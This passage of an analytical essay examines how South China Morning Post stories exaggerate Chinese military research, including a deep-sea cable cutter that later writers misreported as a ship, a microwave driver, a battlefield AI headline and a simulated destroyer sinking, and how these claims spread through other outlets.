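The test therefore shows, with 95% confidence, that the true rate is at least about 86%, which allows for one miss in seven shots. To show a rate of at least 95% with the same confidence, the drone would have needed 59 hits in a row. The calculation assumes that one shot did not affect the next, and it does not cover moving targets or rapid fire.

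Chen's story gave the drone's height as "10 metres (3.2 feet)", but 10 metres is about 33 feet. Twelve days later, his story about a small hypersonic missile converted 80 millimetres to 3.4 inches instead of 3.1. These mistakes are minor, but an editor could have caught both without knowing anything about weapons.

### Components described as weapons

Several SCMP stories describe a part as if it were the complete weapon. In March 2025 the newspaper reported that China was using an ancient weaving technique to solve the problem of cracking in the F-22's stealth coating. The researchers had knitted a fabric with conductive yarn, set it in resin, and measured how well it absorbed radio waves (about 90%) and how much force it took to break it. The SCMP wrote that the stealth technology "aboard" Chinese fighters might owe its resilience to this kind of weaving, but the paper reported only these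 two kinds of test on a sample. The researchers are partly to blame, because they claimed in their abstract that the material met the requirements for use in stealth.

The same thing happened in February 2026 with Chen's story about a device called the TPG1000Cs. The headline calls it a "20GW microwave weapon that can fire 60-second bursts", but Chen's opening describes it more accurately as a compact "driver" for such a weapon. A driver supplies electrical power to a separate component that produces the microwaves, and some of the power is lost on the way.

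Chen also wrote that the device could deliver 20 gigawatts "for up to one full minute". The 20 gigawatts must be the peak power of very short pulses, which the device can repeat for a minute, so the average power would be far lower. To deliver 20 gigawatts continuously for a minute, a five-tonne machine that fits on a truck would have to match the output of about twenty large nuclear reactors and release 1.2 trillion joules, the energy in nearly 290 tonnes of TNT.

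### Headlines that go further than the story

The December 2025 story about drone refuelling has a similar gap between headline and text. Chen called the refuelling a flight test in the first sentence and attributed the claim to scientists involved in the project. He wrote in the opening that the receiving aircraft found, tracked and docked with the tanker by itself, which is a real achievement if it worked as described, but he didn't identify the aircraft there. To reach the "US homeland" mentioned in the headline, a drone swarm would also need enough tankers and a safe place to meet them.

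In April 2026 the South China Morning Post published a story by Chao Kong headlined "China deploys new battlefield AI in command tent. It outsmarts everyone". Kong writes more cautiously in the opening that the military has "reportedly deployed" the program, which is meant to assist battalion commanders, and that it "might think faster than any human". Kong then describes a simulated amphibious assault. If soldiers used the program during an exercise, that would count as a field trial, but it would not show that battalions had received the software for use in operations, which is what most readers will understand by "deploys".

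This last story shows that the problem is not limited to Chen. Not all of Chen's own headlines exaggerate, either. In one from November 2025, researchers "simulate" electronic warfare against Starlink, and in the one about the small hypersonic missile, China "is developing" it. Both verbs make clear what stage the work has reached without lengthening the headline.

Readers can correct the exaggerated headlines on the refuelling, microwave and battlefield AI stories by reading a few sentences further. This is harder with the hypersonic chip story, which doesn't mention the limitation until the 17th paragraph and contradicts it in Chen's own opening. Readers can't correct the F-22 headline this way because the SCMP left out both the simulation and its most important assumption.

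## Framing, repetition abroad and the advice of specialists

An SCMP story about an undersea cable cutter is not about AI, but its spread abroad is easier to trace than that of most of the AI stories. It appeared on 22 March 2025 under the headline "China unveils a powerful deep-sea cable cutter that could reset the world order". Chen wrote it, according to an endnote in the *U.S.-China Security and Foreign Affairs Year in Review* (2025) by the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises the US Congress.

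### A power tool in a water tank

In the paper behind the story, Hu Haolong and colleagues at the China Ship Scientific Research Centre designed an electric tool for cutting seabed cables. It has a diamond-coated grinding wheel 15 centimetres across and a one-kilowatt motor, about as powerful as the one in an ordinary angle grinder. A submersible's robotic arm would hold it. The engineers tested it in a water tank on armoured cables 6 centimetres thick and reported a "cutting failure rate" of 100%, meaning that the cable broke every time.

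According to the SCMP's subheading, "Beijing now has the power to disrupt global communications". Chen wrote that the tool could cut cables at depths of up to 4,000 metres, where its titanium shell and oil-filled seals protect it from the pressure of 400 atmospheres. But Wang points out in Pekingnology that the engineers designed it for 4,000 metres but tested it in shallow water.

Wang makes two mistakes of his own. He accuses the SCMP of hiding that the tool weighs only 5.14 kilograms and has a "fuel tank" of 450 millilitres. The Chinese phrase he quotes gives 5.14 kilograms as the mass in water, so the tool is heavier on land. The 450 millilitres is the volume of oil inside the housing, which helps the housing withstand the pressure, and an electric grinder has no fuel tank. The tool's small size is a weak argument anyway, since a small tool can cut a thin cable, and Chen called the device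 "compact" in the first sentence.

The SCMP also wrongly described 4,000 metres as twice the maximum depth of existing communication cables. The Pacific floor, which dozens of cables cross, is typically about that deep, as The Maritime Executive's *Chinese Researchers Build Saw That Can Cut Cables at 4,000M Depths* (2025) explains. Cynthia Mehboob's *Cutting through the narrative*, published by the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, cites advice from the International Cable Protection Committee that cables at that depth are about as thick as a garden hose, typically 17 to 21 millimetres. Companies normally armour cables only in water shallower than about 1,500 metres, where anchors and fishing gear can reach them.

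The tank test therefore dealt with the easier part of the problem, since a thin, unarmoured cable is not hard to cut. The engineers had not tried the hard part, which is finding the cable 4,000 metres down and working there. In shallow water a saboteur doesn't need a special tool, because a ship can drag an anchor across the cable.

Chen's claim that no country had "officially disclosed" such a device before is also doubtful. A journal article by engineers is not an official disclosure, and if it were, some Chinese patents would count too. Jason Hsu, a former Taiwanese legislator now at the Hudson Institute in Washington, lists several in testimony to the commission, including a PLA Navy institute's 2013 patent for a device to cut and retrieve deep-sea optical cables (Hsu (2026), in *Testimony before the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission*). The SCMP nevertheless repeated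 both the claim and the headline in a roundup of its recent science stories (South China Morning Post, *China’s deep-sea cable cutter, centuries-old puzzle, next-gen drones*).

### How the tool became a ship

Bloomberg reported the story on the day it appeared, and the shipping news site gCaptain republished Bloomberg's report as *China Discloses Powerful Deep-Sea Cable Cutter, SCMP Reports*. Bloomberg attributed the claims to the SCMP but kept the idea that "China" had disclosed something. Wang lists Bloomberg among those the story misled, along with CNN, the German research institute MERICS, the Lowy Institute and "top China experts on Twitter".

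In CNN's *'Invasion' barges and deep-sea cable cutters*, Xiong, Gan and Cheung repeated the error about cable depth, but they wrote that researchers had "claimed" to have developed the cutter. They also consulted a specialist, Collin Koh of the S. Rajaratnam School of International Studies in Singapore, whose comments would have improved the SCMP's story. Koh said that cable-cutting tools are common in maintenance work, that this one might exist only as an experiment, and that whether anyone could use it in operations was "a big question mark". The political context alarmed him, because Chinese ships had recently damaged cables near Taiwan and in the Baltic Sea.

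The Maritime Executive, a trade magazine, published a better account of the paper a day after the SCMP. It credited "Chinese researchers" rather than China, mentioned the laboratory test and explained the institute's connection with the navy's shipbuilder, but its headline presents the 4,000-metre depth as proven.

The worst distortion came from *China's Underwater Power Play*, in which two researchers at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, wrote that the Chinese institute had developed a ship able to cut cables at 4,000 metres. The SCMP had instead described a device for submersibles. The word "Ship" in the institute's name may have caused the confusion. The researchers drew a large conclusion from their mistake, writing that the ship "should silence any doubts regarding the threat of intentional cuts".

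Other writers then repeated it:

- In May 2025 Cartusciello, in *Underwater Frontlines*, a blog post for the Pacific Forum, a research institute in Hawaii, described a Chinese "cable-cutting ship" with a six-inch grinding wheel.
- In December 2025 the German broadcaster DW told its readers that China had "already developed" such a ship, and named CSIS as its source (DW's *Security concerns grow for critical US-Asia deep-sea cables* (2025)).
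- In March 2026 Hsu told the commission about the institute's design from early 2025, and then about a "new ship" that China had unveiled in the middle of that year. The ship had the same wheel, turning at the same speed, and the same maximum depth. His wording closely follows Cartusciello's, so the blog post was probably his source.

By this point, one tool in a tank was being described as two separate Chinese advances. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission itself had been more careful four months earlier, when its report called the cutter a "new design" that was "reportedly capable" of working at that depth and cited the paper alongside Chen's story. However, the report's dates are inconsistent, because the text dates the scientists' unveiling of the design to February 2025, while the endnote places the paper in the journal's seventh issue of 2024.

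The Washington Times (2025) summarised the commission's findings and also counted the cutter twice, as a design from February and as a device from March. It added that the device "is deployed" on crewed and uncrewed submersibles, but the SCMP had said only that the engineers designed it for use on them.

The SCMP introduced the idea of a government revealing a new power, and it didn't link to the paper, which made the later mistakes harder to catch. It isn't responsible for the ship, which it never mentioned, or for the word "deployed". Writers at CSIS and The Washington Times could have avoided their mistakes by reading the SCMP's first three paragraphs more carefully.

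The story about robots on the Tiangong space station spread in a similar way. China in Space lists headlines from other outlets that followed the SCMP's, including one about shielding the station from "Elon Musk's satellite swarm". The Indian broadcaster WION went further and accused China of violating the Outer Space Treaty. The treaty bans nuclear weapons and other weapons of mass destruction in orbit, so a small robot that pushes a spacecraft away would not obviously break it, even if China had built one. The SCMP did have some basis for its story. It quoted the lecturer listing, in the present tense, "releasing a small robot to grab and redirect the object" as one way to respond to an intruder. China in Space regards this as academic speculation, but a reporter who heard only that sentence could easily have thought it described current practice.

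### News stories as messages from Beijing

Mehboob found that the cutter story did not fit the facts about cables, and asked what the device was for if deep-sea cables have no armour. Mehboob concluded that the "very public unveiling" was a form of strategic communication, in which Beijing had arranged for the tool to appear first in a journal and then in the SCMP. The mismatch could also have meant that the newspaper had exaggerated.

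Wang's reply in Pekingnology is persuasive. The paper appeared in a minor Chinese-language journal, available through a subscription database, and went largely unnoticed for about a month until the SCMP wrote about it. A government that wanted to frighten its rivals would have had many better ways to do it. Mehboob offers no evidence that officials brought the paper to the newspaper's attention. They may have, but an editor who regularly looks for military research in Chinese journals could easily have found it without help.

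Other analysts reached the same conclusion as Mehboob or built on it. *China's Undersea Cable-Cutting Technology*, from MiDAS, a research institute of Malaysia's defence ministry, discusses "China's decision to publicise this technology" and suggests deterrence as a motive. Captain Sarabjeet Parmar, an Indian naval analyst, told India's World that the news was a Chinese ploy to test reactions abroad, and the magazine cited the Lowy article in support. An Australian Air Force website recommended Mehboob's article in April 2025 with a summary that called the cutter "designed to create uncertainty". Mehboob had been more cautious, writing that Beijing was "potentially" seeking to assert its power. These interpretations all rest on the assumption that the Chinese state chose to publicise the tool, and the only public event anyone has pointed to is the SCMP story.

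Commander Edward Black and Sidharth Kaushal made a more elaborate argument of this kind in their RUSI commentary on the simulated sinking of a Chinese destroyer. In the simulation, ten American Long Range Anti-Ship Missiles (LRASMs) attack a Type 055 destroyer in the South China Sea. The Chinese side disables the missiles' radar and satellite navigation, but the missiles still find the ship with heat sensors.

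Black and Kaushal considered why the PLA might want to publicise a defeat. An LRASM's radar is passive, meaning it detects signals from the ship and emits none of its own. To jam it with a directed signal, the defenders would need to know quite precisely where the missile is. The researchers might therefore be hinting that China can track a stealthy missile, and perhaps shoot it down. The researchers also claimed to have modelled the missile's flight in detail, which could mean that China had obtained secret American data, or wanted the US to think so and lose confidence in the weapon. Publishing a defeat could also make the PLA look willing to face its weaknesses.

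They call these ideas "plausible rationales" and acknowledge the simulation's limits. It covered only electronic defences, leaving out the guns and missiles a destroyer would use against an incoming missile, as well as support from radar aircraft and fighters. The institute that ran it belongs to China Electronics Technology Corporation, a state-owned radar and electronic warfare company. Black and Kaushal point out that companies run war games to develop and sell products, and suggest that this one may have been partly a sales pitch. That explanation requires the fewest assumptions and does not depend on the simulation being a message to Washington.

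Their technical argument relies on the newspaper's account of the simulation. If the researchers had given the missile an ordinary active radar in their model, or the SCMP had described the radar loosely, there would be no hint about tracking it. Whether jamming succeeds in a simulation also depends on how well the programmers assumed the jammer would work.

The political argument has another weakness. Black and Kaushal write that the researchers decided to "provide interviews" to the SCMP, presumably with official encouragement or at least approval, but they quote no interview and give no other evidence that one took place. The simulation had already appeared in an academic journal, and SCMP reporters often quote researchers directly from their papers, as Chen did with Hu. Staff at a defence institute probably do need permission to publish their work, but letting them publish in a Chinese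 journal is different from deciding to send the US a message through a Hong Kong newspaper.

### When a military frame is fair

Wang objects that the SCMP's focus on military uses "securitizes" Chinese science, meaning it leads readers to see research mainly as a threat. He thinks the newspaper's influence abroad makes the effect worse.

His comparison with coverage of American science is weaker than it looks because the two militaries differ in how much they disclose. The American military and its suppliers announce many of their projects, so reporters have less need to search journals for them. The PLA discloses far less, and journals are one of the few places where its researchers describe their work publicly.

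Sometimes the military connection is real and relevant, as with the cutter, despite the exaggeration. The US put Hu's institute under export restrictions in December 2020 for acquiring American components to support the PLA. Its parent company builds the navy's ships, and the institute also studies how vessels withstand explosions. Besides the 2013 patent, Hsu lists one from 2022 in which the PLA's naval engineering university described a system for cutting a cable and securing both ends.

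Parmar also doubts the civilian explanation, because miners need drills or scoops, not precision cutters. This is a fair point about mining, but Chen also gave salvage as a purpose, and a salvage crew may well need to cut cables. A fair report would have given the engineers' stated purpose, the institute's ties to the navy and the history of the patents. Chen did mention the civilian purpose, but only in a single clause before moving on to Guam, where cuts could affect the US military. None of the passages Wang quotes from the paper concerns Guam.

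The SCMP had much less reason to use a military frame in its October 2024 story about a giant whirlpool in the South China Sea. The newspaper asked in the headline whether the whirlpool had caught the USS Connecticut, an American submarine that hit an object on 2 October 2021. Chinese scientists had surveyed the whirlpool from 15 to 21 September that year. Nobody outside the US Navy knows exactly where the accident happened, so the newspaper relied on an outside estimate to place the submarine within the whirlpool's range. It admitted that a connection was "uncertain", and the US Navy had already blamed the crew.

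The SCMP also wrote that the Chinese government had "declassified" the survey. According to Wang, the researchers had announced the project in 2018, presented it at a livestreamed conference in January 2023 and released data about the survey by May 2024. The supposed declassification was just the publication of a paper. Wang is right that the newspaper made open science sound secret, but he goes too far in suggesting that it implied Chinese researchers had a role in the accident.

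In a smaller example, the SCMP reported that China's State Radio Monitoring Centre had "supervised" an experiment in detecting a drone with Starlink signals. Wang found no such statement in the paper. One of the five authors worked at the centre's Shenzhen station while studying for a doctorate at Wuhan University, where the other four were based. The newspaper seems to have presented this student's job as government control of the project.

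Authors' employers, their stated purposes and any military funding are good reasons to mention the military, but the coincidental presence of a ship in the same sea is not.

### What specialists look for

Koh and Mehboob both commented on a story that carried Chen's byline, but neither names Chen, and their criticism concerns the cutter and the coverage of it, not Chen's other reporting. A commentary from the Lowy Institute gives more general advice about China, without mentioning the SCMP. It recommends distinguishing what is possible from what is probable, and asking why a story is so easy to believe. Its main example is the idea that China will invade Taiwan by 2027. That year was a target for modernising the PLA, but many people read it as a deadline for war, and repetition made the deadline seem established. The story of the cable-cutting ship gained credibility in the same way, as each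 new writer could cite the one before.

Stronger evidence comes from several independent sources. CNN's article on the cable cutter also covers three Chinese barges that link up to form a pier more than 800 metres long. Xiong and colleagues worked out where someone had filmed the barges, confirmed the location with satellite images and found an official notice that closed the same waters to shipping for "maritime tests". Later images showed a cargo ferry docked beside one of the barges. This evidence shows that the barges exist and have been at sea, which nobody could say of the cutter. It doesn't prove that China will use the barges to invade Taiwan, and some analysts suggest they could deliver humanitarian aid.

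Software is harder to photograph than hardware, so researchers who study the PLA's use of AI look for patterns across many documents. In February 2026 CSET published a study of thousands of requests for proposal (RFPs), notices in which the PLA asks suppliers to bid for work. Unlike a professor's paper, an RFP shows that some part of the military wants a product and is looking for a supplier. It doesn't show that a supplier delivered the product or that it worked, and the most secret projects are unlikely to appear in public notices. The following month RAND, an American research organisation, published a study of more than 100 articles from 16 journals, which shows what Chinese military writers think about AI but not what units have received.

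Both studies found that the PLA is investing seriously in AI, so an exaggerated story about one battlefield program is a reason to doubt that program but not the wider effort. The same is true of cable cutting. In April 2026 a Chinese research ship tested a different cutting device at a depth of 3,500 metres, according to Ubirata Online (2026), citing China's Ministry of Natural Resources. Hu and colleagues had not reported a deep-sea trial of their grinder.
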